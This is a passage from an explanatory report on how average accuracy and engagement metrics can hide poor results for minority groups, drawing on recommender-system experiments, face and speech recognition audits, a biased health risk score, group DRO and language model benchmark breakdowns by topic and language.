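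The most favourable result comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a test, on 10% of the app's traffic, of a new training method designed to recover interests that biased data had hidden. Users gave positive feedback in more categories, and more of them kept returning. Viewing time and the number of completed videos stayed the same or rose. The method changed both which videos people saw and how varied those videos were, so better matches, rather than variety, could explain some or all of the improvement in retention.

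*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports a smaller gain at Dewu, a Chinese shopping app. The researchers added a source of unfamiliar products based on interests that a language model inferred from each user's searches. Two measures of novelty rose by 4.6% and 4.9%, and engagement rose by 0.3% or less. Even in the new source, only 26.5% of the products counted as novel, compared with 16.2% in the app's other sources. In this test, a small increase in novelty did no immediate harm, but a larger one might have had a different effect.

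*Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) describes a ten-day test with about 400,000 users. The method favours sets of items that are individually relevant but unlike one another. The method's two versions raised a measure of diversity by 12.1% and 14.6%, but the researchers report a trade-off with relevance.

In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a 53-day field study, people clicked on 65.4% of standard recommendations and 62.1% of more diverse ones. Users could turn on the diverse mode themselves, so the two figures may reflect different people or different moods. The researchers suggest offering variety as an option instead of imposing it.

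News sites have had some success in making recommendations both accurate and diverse. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an earlier month-long test in which a reinforcement learning system raised both clicks and the diversity of articles read. In another test, giving more weight to recent articles made recommendations more diverse without significantly changing their accuracy.

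A firm should therefore not assume that variety will reduce engagement or that it will keep customers. Most of these tests used a new algorithm that the researchers had built, and companies have less reason to publish tests that fail.

### One round of recommending, choosing and retraining

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated a site with 100 users. Each user's tastes stayed fixed, and each round had four steps.

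1. The recommender ranks the available items for each user, using everyone's past choices.
2. The site mixes new items into the list.
3. Each user chooses one item they have not chosen before. They multiply how much they expect to like it by 1/n^0.8, where n is its place in the list, and pick the item with the highest result.
4. The site adds these choices to its records and retrains the recommender.

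Suppose Ann would value the film in first place at 0.3 and the one in tenth place at 0.9. The first film scores 0.3 and the tenth scores 0.9/10^0.8 = 0.14, so she picks the first. She would pick the tenth only if she expected to like it more than 6.3 times as much as the first. The recommender then treats her choice of the first film as evidence of her taste and may move that film up the list for Ben, whose past choices resemble hers.

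Chaney and colleagues compared pairs of users to see whether people's choices became too similar. If Ann and Ben have each chosen ten items and four are the same, they have chosen 16 different items between them, so their overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. Some overlap is reasonable because people share tastes, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same pair would have under a perfect recommender.

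When the site trained its recommender only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained every round, every method except random recommendation made similar users overlap too much. The excess overlap kept growing, but users did not get more value from their choices. Users who got less value generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour.

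The difference in results between training once and retraining is good evidence that feedback matters within the model, but feedback isn't the only thing that differs between the two. A recommender trained once also can't recommend items that arrive later, so users soon run out of good recommendations and rely more on the new items mixed into the list.

The loop also affects offline tests. If the hidden records come from people who used one recommender, similar recommenders have an advantage. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, which supplies much of the field's test data and recommends films by collaborative filtering.

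### When badly served users leave

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let users leave the site, as Hashimoto and colleagues did in their model of repeated training. Chaney and colleagues' users stay however poor the recommendations are. The site in *Stay or Stray* has mainstream users and niche users, and it predicts which group each visitor belongs to. People in a group become more likely to visit after a correct prediction and less likely after a wrong one. The recommender learns from whoever visits.

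A group's visits eventually rise to their maximum if the recommender stays right about the group 51% of the time, but fall to zero if it stays right only 49% of the time. This sharp cut-off comes from the equations, which count right and wrong guesses equally. Real users may tolerate more or fewer mistakes.

Shashidhar and colleagues derive the mainstream share of users above which niche users start to leave, which was 35% in their main example. Both groups stayed when mainstream users made up a quarter of the total, but niche users disappeared when the groups were the same size. Even with equal numbers, mainstream users had more influence on the model because their data had larger values.

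The threshold can also move. In another example, mainstream users made up 50%, below the starting threshold of 53.2%, so both groups began to visit more often. As their visiting rates changed, the threshold fell to 49%, and niche users then left. An operator who checked only the early trend would have expected to keep both groups.

Both groups stay if their data differ enough for the recommender to tell them apart. In the researchers' simulations, equalising the two groups' error rates also reduced the bias.

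The researchers compared the model with about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. They counted listeners as having left if they went 30 days without any activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music had left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, but niche listeners might also leave because a rival has a better catalogue for them. Fitting the model to the service's data and finding that simulated niche users leave doesn't rule that out, because the model already assumes that people leave when recommendations are poor.

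### Eight algorithms over fifty rounds

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) ran eight personalised algorithms for 50 rounds on four datasets. In each round, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and usually gave it a high rating. The researchers then retrained the algorithms.

Nearly every algorithm made recommendations more concentrated over time. The two main datasets were a large set of MovieLens ratings and data from Epinions. On both, iALS and EASE were among the most accurate algorithms but recommended relatively little of the catalogue. iALS, a matrix factorisation method, favoured items of middling popularity and avoided both the biggest hits and the most obscure items, so accurate algorithms did not always favour bestsellers. Mult-VAE, a neural network, had medium to high accuracy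 and covered much more of the catalogue than iALS or EASE.

Two corrections that reorder the finished lists kept working for all 50 rounds on MovieLens, but only at fairly strong settings. One was a version of Steck's calibration that matched popularity instead of genre. On the sparser Epinions data, the corrections sometimes had little effect.

The accuracy scores become harder to interpret as the simulation goes on, because an algorithm can score better by predicting what it recommended earlier. The Epinions data started with about 300,000 records, and 50 choices by each of 8,485 users added about 424,000 more. By the end, nearly 60% of the records came from users picking at random from the algorithm's own lists.

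### What drives the spiral, and what limits it

In both Chaney and colleagues' simulation and this one, the recommender strongly influences what people choose and then learns from those choices. A smaller example shows how much the results depend on how often people follow recommendations.

Suppose 60% of viewers prefer film A and 40% prefer film B. The site always recommends the film with more past views. If 30% of viewers follow the recommendation and the rest choose for themselves, A gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of views. If 90% follow it, A gets 96%.

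Now suppose B gets ahead early by luck. If 30% of viewers follow the recommendation, B gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of later views and stays ahead, although fewer people prefer it. B stays ahead whenever more than a sixth of viewers follow the recommendation. Below that level, viewers' own choices eventually put A back in front.

Lee and Hosanagar cite estimates from 2008 that recommendations led to about 35% of sales at Amazon and 60% of choices on Netflix. Both figures are well above a sixth, but they include items that people would have chosen anyway, so the real influence of recommendations is smaller. Real sites also recommend different items to different people, which weakens the effect.

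Several changes to the assumptions would slow or stop the spiral:

- **People find items in other ways.** Search, friends and reviews give the site evidence that its own recommendations did not produce. Holzleitner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which consumption became less diverse as users relied more on recommendations.
- **The site shows some items at random.** A film that has fallen behind then has a chance to collect new views.
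- **Training corrects for exposure.** In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could make users less alike and also increase the value they got.
- **The recommender can tell groups apart.** It can then serve niche users well even if most of its data come from other people.

### Do clicks and accuracy select for narrower recommendations?

Choosing whichever system gets the most purchases or clicks has no single effect on exposure. By this rule, the retailer would add the "also bought" panel, and its sales would become more concentrated. Spotify would choose personalised podcasts, which would narrow the average listener's range but spread listening over more podcasts. It did release the personalised version to all users a few weeks after the test, in a less prominent position. Kuaishou would have no reason, based on short-term engagement, to reject the more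 diverse system.

There is less direct evidence about choosing systems by offline accuracy. Holzleitner and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could favour systems that recommend less of the catalogue, but their users picked at random from what they saw. None of the live tests compared a system chosen for its offline accuracy with one chosen by another rule, so they can't show whether this happens.

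Narrower recommendations also don't always make users worse off. Personalising podcasts reduced variety among listeners but helped many more people find something they wanted to play. At the retailer, concentration increased, but individual diversity did not consistently fall. Klimashevskaia and colleagues point out that a news site could gain clicks at first by promoting celebrity gossip and then lose readers' interest over time. Promoting gossip might therefore look successful in a two-week test.

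The strongest sign of a loss is that niche listeners left the music service about twice as often as mainstream ones. A firm could test whether the choice of target caused the difference by choosing one recommender by short-term clicks and another by long-term retention, assigning users to them at random, and following both groups for several months. It would also need to ask users whether they were glad of what they had watched or bought, because people can keep using a service that doesn't satisfy them.

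## Face, speech and medical models: average accuracy and the worst-served group

Hidden accuracy gaps between groups are easier to find in classifiers than in recommenders, provided somebody has recorded which group each test case belongs to. A photo used to test a face recogniser usually shows a known person, so the tester can count mistakes directly, but nobody knows for certain whether a user would have liked a film they never saw.

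### Three commercial face classifiers

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photo whether someone is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing sets of test photos, so the researchers built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers combined into "lighter" and "darker".

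The table shows the error rates from April and May 2017.

| Group | Share of photos | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3% does not show that the product was wrong for one in five darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

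The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting, which could have caused some of the errors. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were consistent and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The errors could be due to face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data and correlated with skin colour, rather than to skin colour itself.

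In the audit, Microsoft had the lowest error both overall and for darker-skinned women, the worst-served group, so a customer who chose by the average would also have chosen the best product for that group. The ranking did change for darker-skinned men, for whom Face++ had a much lower error than Microsoft.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

Recognising a face is a different task from guessing someone's sex. A face recogniser calculates how similar the faces in two photos are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

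The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. According to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally make more errors for some groups than for others. The differences are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positives are usually more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and old, though there are exceptions.

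In one test, NIST searched a database of about 350,000 people. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database produced a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database held more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). A search for an East Asian woman therefore had 3.4 times as many chances to match someone from the same group. Dividing the gap by 3.4 still leaves a difference of about 60-fold per comparison.

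*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST researcher, reports false match rates for another algorithm. In single comparisons at one fixed threshold, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Even very low false match rates add up when an algorithm compares a face with a whole database. In an example from NIST, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The chance of a false match in each comparison is 1 in 100,000 for two women, 1 in 10 million for two men, and zero for a woman and a man.

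- For a woman who is not in the database, the expected number of false matches is 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 18%.
- For a man, the expected number is 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008, and the chance of at least one is about 0.8%.

Women make up only a fifth of the database, but a woman is more than 20 times as likely as a man to get a false match, so a small group can account for most of the errors.

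NIST attributes the uneven false positives to training data that lack diversity and to training that doesn't aim for equal rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend more on the photo. For example, a camera can underexpose dark skin or photograph a tall person's face at a bad angle.

The most accurate algorithm doesn't necessarily have the most even error rates across groups. Grother raises this question with an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in 2020. The highest false match rate on its chart is about 1 in 150, though its threshold is meant to give about 1 in 33,000 overall. However, a summary of NIST's 2019 study, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), mentions highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives, so high accuracy doesn't require uneven errors.

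Average error and the gaps between groups can also shrink together. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both were falling among the newest algorithms that estimate a person's age.

### Police searches in the UK

British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to search a national database of more than 19 million custody photos. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the government. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These rates apply to a lower setting of the tool, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

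Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known of the bias for more than a year and had successfully lobbied against a measure that addressed it, because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, found out only in late 2025. Its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

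This is closer to a selection effect than any of the recommender experiments, because the police had a less biased alternative and rejected it. But they chose by the number of leads, which includes false leads as well as true ones, whereas average accuracy would have favoured the alternative.

This system presents matches as suggestions to a trained operator, so a false positive does not necessarily lead to an arrest. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says has "no statistically significant" bias. In the United States, human review has not always prevented wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases tied to face recognition errors by March 2026.

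### Speech recognition

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and white speakers, matched by age and gender, from five US cities. They measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 20 words and the transcript has two wrong, one missing and one added, the rate is 4/20 = 0.20.

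The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five products had a substantial gap, so a customer could not have avoided it by switching between them.

The researchers also counted the short samples in which at least half the words were transcribed wrongly, which makes a transcript practically useless. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, this happened in more than 20% of samples from Black speakers and fewer than 2% of samples from white speakers. That is more than a tenfold difference, while the average error rates differ less than twofold, so reporting only an average for each group would still have hidden much of the harm.

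The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The researchers concluded that it came from how the systems processed sounds, not from unfamiliar words or grammar, and recommended more diverse training data. These figures are for products from 2020, and speech recognition has changed a great deal since.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

*Gender Shades* and the speech audit found errors that an average had hidden. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) found a different problem in a commercial risk score that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

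The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one can see a doctor easily and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A perfect cost predictor would give the first person the higher score. Testing its accuracy separately for Black and white patients would not reveal this problem, because its cost predictions would be right for both groups.

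The problem was therefore the choice of target rather than a misleading average. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The closest parallel in recommender systems is the effect of exposure, since medical bills record the care people managed to get, much as a rating log records the films people happened to come across.

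### Training for the worst group

Researchers can test the effect of a different training target by keeping the data and the network the same and changing only the target. Audits of finished products can't show this effect. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) ran such a test with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation).

One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photos set against land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. A model can score well on average by using the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds that are on land. Researchers call such a misleading link between a feature and the answer a spurious correlation.

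Ordinary training minimises the average error, while group DRO minimises the error of whichever group is served worst. The method repeats three steps:

1. Measure each group's error on a batch of training cases.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its error), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted error.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have errors of 0.2 and 1.2. If η is 1, which is much larger than normal, the new weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the next adjustment gives more weight to the second group's error.

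How much the average worsens depends on how far the groups conflict. In the earlier example, where 90% of users want 1, the rest want −1 and everyone gets the same number, minimising the worst group's error moves the answer from 0.8 to 0. The minority's error falls from 3.24 to 1, but the average error rises from 0.36 to 1. The groups in Waterbirds conflict much less, because a model that recognises the bird itself can be right on any background.

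Large networks can fit every training photo. Once every group's training error is zero, group DRO has no worst group left to improve, even if the model still does badly on new photos of the rare group. Group DRO therefore needs regularisation, such as stopping training early, to limit how closely the model fits its training data.

Worst-group accuracy is also an average, over the members of one group, so it can hide differences within that group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), researchers changed the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset. On the original data, an earlier method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the researchers' own method, so someone choosing by that score would have picked PDE. After the change, PDE's score fell by about 34.7%, while the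 researchers' method held up much better.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO can protect only groups that somebody has defined. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines cases where the labels leave out important groups. For example, a single "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. A model could detect most lung cancers and still miss many tumours of one kind.

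The researchers used three ways to look for such failures:

- Schema completion adds more detailed labels to the test images, so that testers can score each subtype.
- Error auditing looks for patterns in the cases the model got wrong.
- Algorithmic measurement uses a program to group similar images, then compares performance between the groups.

They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Simple automatic grouping could help find these subsets, but it usually groups images by the network's internal description of them, and training encourages the network to discard details that don't seem relevant to the diagnosis. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these details can include differences in how a hospital took the image. If such a difference causes errors, the affected images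 may not end up in the same group.

Breaking results down by age or sex may also miss these failures, because clinically important failures don't always follow the categories that hospitals record (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). Methods such as Hashimoto and colleagues' can train a model without group labels, but developers still need a way to find out which patients a deployed model works poorly for.

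### When the best model on one test is also best on another

Models that are more accurate on average on one dataset are often more accurate on other data too, which makes ranking them by their average less harmful. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models' accuracy on ordinary test data with their accuracy on data from different conditions. The two were strongly correlated on several collections of everyday images, on satellite images and on wildlife photos, across different types of model, training settings and amounts of training data.

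This is good evidence that rank reversals are uncommon under many kinds of change, but it is not evidence against hidden gaps in accuracy. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on the ordinary test, and 60%, 67% and 74% on photos from a new place. The ranking is the same on both, but a user in the new place gets much less accurate results than you would expect from the ordinary test.

Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. Later researchers studied when the pattern fails and found that spurious correlations are important.

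*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracy on different groups within the same data. When the data contained a spurious correlation, the results followed a curved "moon shape" instead of a straight line. A curve makes it harder to predict one group's accuracy from another's, but as long as the curve keeps rising, the model that is better for one group is also better for the other.

The ranking can also reverse completely. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue to the answer, and gave some training images the wrong label. Models that did better on the ordinary data also did better on data where colour was a weaker clue when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were. The correlation stayed positive when the researchers stopped training before the models had memorised the wrong labels. They also found a reversal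 on satellite images, for which Miller and colleagues had reported a strong positive correlation.

Spurious correlations also make it harder to estimate accuracy without labelled data. One method measures how often two models agree on new images. When accuracy follows a straight line, agreement usually does too, so developers can use agreement to predict accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, a spurious correlation pushed agreement above the pattern for accuracy. Two models that both rely on the background can agree on a wrong answer.

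*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a range of such methods. They failed on data where a strong spurious correlation defined the groups. They predicted the ranking of models fairly well on another set of images, which was split by category and had no strong spurious correlation. The rank correlation between predicted and actual rankings, averaged over five methods, was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the category.

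### The four conditions in these cases

The mathematical models suggested four things to check before blaming an average: unequal weights, test data shaped by exposure, a signal that is easy to use, and a real conflict between groups.

A face classifier's average error depends heavily on each group's share of the test set. In IJB-A, an older set of photos, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men 59.4%. If each product had the same error rate for each group as in *Gender Shades*, its overall error would be much lower on IJB-A's mix of people.

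| Product | Overall error, *Gender Shades* mix | Overall error, IJB-A mix |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 5.1% |

All three products would look more than twice as accurate, although nobody would get better results. The order of the products would stay the same.

Something like exposure can also affect which faces are in the test data. Buolamwini and Gebru note that builders of large datasets often use a face detector to collect photos. If the detector misses certain faces, the benchmark leaves those people out and can't show how badly a recogniser would perform on them. The health score is a clearer case, because its spending records depended on access to care.

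In the Waterbirds dataset, a model can take a shortcut by using the background to classify the bird. *Beyond Metadata* describes similar shortcuts in medical imaging, such as marks specific to one hospital's images. Buolamwini and Gebru could not check the commercial classifiers for shortcuts because the companies did not describe their training data.

The evidence for a real conflict between groups is the weakest of the four. The face recognisers that perform more evenly across groups and the improvements in age estimation suggest that developers can often help one group without hurting another. A conflict arises once a system is in use, because it usually has to apply one threshold to everyone. NIST advises operators to set that threshold for the group with the most false positives, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everybody.

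### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to document both overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific groups of people they intend the system for. Where appropriate, the instructions for users must also describe performance for these groups. The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into other products, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

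The same amendment may make testing by group easier. A developer needs to know people's ethnicity or health status to compare results between groups, and data protection law restricts the use of that information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

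## Language model benchmarks broken down by subject, language and user

Developers often compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The headline score is usually the share of questions a model gets right, so a subject with more questions counts for more, as day trips did in the bus company's punctuality figure. Some leaderboards instead rank models by users' votes.

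The college physics part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has 102 questions. In *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi sorted them into seven topics and tested several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The table shows how many questions a small model and a larger one got right.

| Topic | Questions | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
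| Quantum mechanics | 23 | 15 | 17 |
| Classical physics | 21 | 10 | 13 |
| Physical phenomena and applications | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| Special relativity | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Solid state physics | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Thermodynamics | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Electromagnetism | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 102 | 60 (58.8%) | 71 (69.6%) |

Eight of the larger model's 11 extra correct answers come from one topic. The smaller model does better in two topics, but only by two questions in special relativity and one in electromagnetism. On six questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would score between 50% and 83% about four times in five, so these reversals could easily be chance. If every topic counted equally, the larger model would still score higher, by 70.9% to 63.7%.

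BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has many more questions per topic, so it gives better evidence. Qwen3-14B had the highest overall score of the five Qwen3 models and was best or tied for best in all ten topics. The largest Gemma 3 model beat the next largest overall, 87.1% to 85.3%, but scored lower in two of the ten topics, by 3.5 and 0.8 points. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where models that did better on one kind of data usually did better on another.

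### One number for how even the results are

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called Harmony, which they want developers to report alongside accuracy. To calculate it, they first group the benchmark's questions by how similar the model's predicted answers are. For each of the k groups, w is the group's share of the questions and a is the model's accuracy on them. The model's overall accuracy is μ.

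1. Calculate how close each group's accuracy is to the overall score: K = exp(−((a − μ)/b)²).
2. Multiply each K by w, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Call these p.
3. Harmony = −(sum of p ln p)/ln k.

The number b sets how quickly K falls as a group's accuracy moves away from the overall score. It is about 1.48 times the median distance between the groups' accuracies and their median, with a minimum of 0.02. Harmony is 1 when every group has the same p, and close to 0 when one group has nearly all of the total p.

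Suppose a model scores 70%, 80% and 90% on a test's three equal topics. The overall score is 80% and b is 0.148. For the three topics, K is 0.63, 1 and 0.63, so p is 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. Harmony is then 0.98. The table compares this test with three others.

| Shares of questions | Accuracy by topic | Overall score | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 70%, 80%, 90% | 80% | 0.98 |
| One third each | 60%, 80%, 100% | 80% | 0.98 |
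| 90%, 5%, 5% | 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 90%, 60%, 50% | 83% | 0.07 |

In the last row, one large topic hides poor results on two small ones, which is the case Harmony is meant to catch. But the second row has the same Harmony as the first, even though its gaps are twice as large, because b doubles along with the gaps. In the third row, the overall score equals the accuracy on every topic, yet Harmony is low because one topic has most of the questions. Readers looking for hidden gaps are better off with the accuracy for each topic.

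A model can also have high Harmony and low accuracy. On MMLU's college biology questions, the smallest of the five Qwen3 models had the highest Harmony, 0.95, because it got only about half the questions right in every topic. The largest had a Harmony of 0.86, although its accuracy was at least 87% in every topic.

### Removing questions that resemble each other

The researchers calculated Harmony for 19 benchmarks and 36 open models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). Harmony varied a lot between benchmarks. Larger models had more even results in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even results in the Qwen and Llama families. Grouping questions by the similarity of their text, which doesn't depend on the model being tested, gave similar Harmony values, with a correlation of 0.90.

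To find out how much over-represented topics affect scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed questions that were very similar to others, taking out as little as 5% of the questions from benchmarks with high Harmony and up to 50% from those with low Harmony. Scores on the more even benchmarks, such as BoolQ, stayed about the same. Scores on the less even ones, such as PubMedQA, a test on medical research, often changed significantly.

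Removing more questions could itself cause a bigger change, so the researchers repeated the test with the same share removed from every benchmark, from 10% to 50%, and the pattern held. Some headline scores therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes. This doesn't show which mix is right, or that any model would overtake another, since every model's score could change by the same amount.

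The researchers also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. Harmony dipped early and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy changed only slightly. A developer who stopped training when average accuracy levelled off might therefore miss later improvements in weak topics, much as Bachoc and colleagues' work on minority groups suggests. But Harmony doesn't measure accuracy, so its rise alone doesn't show that the weak topics improved.

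### Languages that are hard for every model

Gaps between languages are larger and better documented than gaps between topics. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. It used an existing classification that sorts languages into five tiers by how much text, labelled data and software they have. The table shows scores averaged across all seven models.

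| Language tier | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fewest resources) | 43.2% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 49.7% |
| 3 | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.7% |
| 5 (most resources) | 68.0% | 71.4% |

Not every benchmark covers every language, so some of these differences could come from easier or harder tests. To allow for this, the researchers measured each score in standard deviations from the average on the same test. Tier 1 languages scored 1.02 standard deviations below average on understanding and 0.78 below on reasoning, while tier 5 languages scored 0.75 and 0.81 above. All ten differences between pairs of tiers were statistically significant on both kinds of task after correction for multiple comparisons.

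Uppadhyay and colleagues then tested whether the same languages were hard for every model. For each benchmark, they ranked the languages by each model's score and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the languages' rank totals are all equal. Suppose three models are tested in English, Hindi and Yoruba. All three score highest in English, but two score lowest in Yoruba and one scores lowest in Hindi. The rank totals are then 3 for English, 7 for Hindi and 8 for Yoruba, and their squared distances from the mean of 6 add up to 14. Perfect agreement would give totals of 3, 6 and 9 and a sum of 18, so W is 14/18, or 0.78.

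Across the 15 benchmarks, W ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, with a median of 0.73. On every benchmark, the models agreed more than they would by chance.

This is strong evidence that all the models share a hidden gap, which a Yoruba speaker can't avoid just by switching models. But it doesn't show whether the model with the highest average is the wrong choice for Yoruba speakers. Suppose model A scores 90% in English and 40% in Yoruba, and model B scores 85% and 60%. Yoruba is harder for both models, yet A is better for English speakers and B is better for Yoruba speakers. If B scored 85% and 30% instead, Yoruba would still be harder for both, but A would be better for speakers of either language.

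### Whether the best model on average is best in every tier

We can look for rank reversals by comparing the models' scores in each tier. The first column of figures below gives each model's average over all 15 benchmarks, and the other columns give its average in each tier, using Uppadhyay and colleagues' results.

| Model | All benchmarks | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
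| Qwen3.5-122B | 70.3% | 51.3% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
| Sarvam-105B | 61.4% | 51.4% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 74.7% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 60.8% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.2% | 36.1% | 41.3% | 49.8% | 66.9% | 73.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 46.3% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 65.8% |
| Sarvam-30B | 36.4% | 24.4% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 35.0% | 44.8% |

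Qwen3.5-122B has the best average score and the best score in tiers 2, 3 and 4. It is 0.1 points behind the best model in tier 1 and 0.2 points behind in tier 5, so someone who chose it for its average would lose almost nothing in any tier. However, its score is still 29 points lower in tier 1 than in tier 5.

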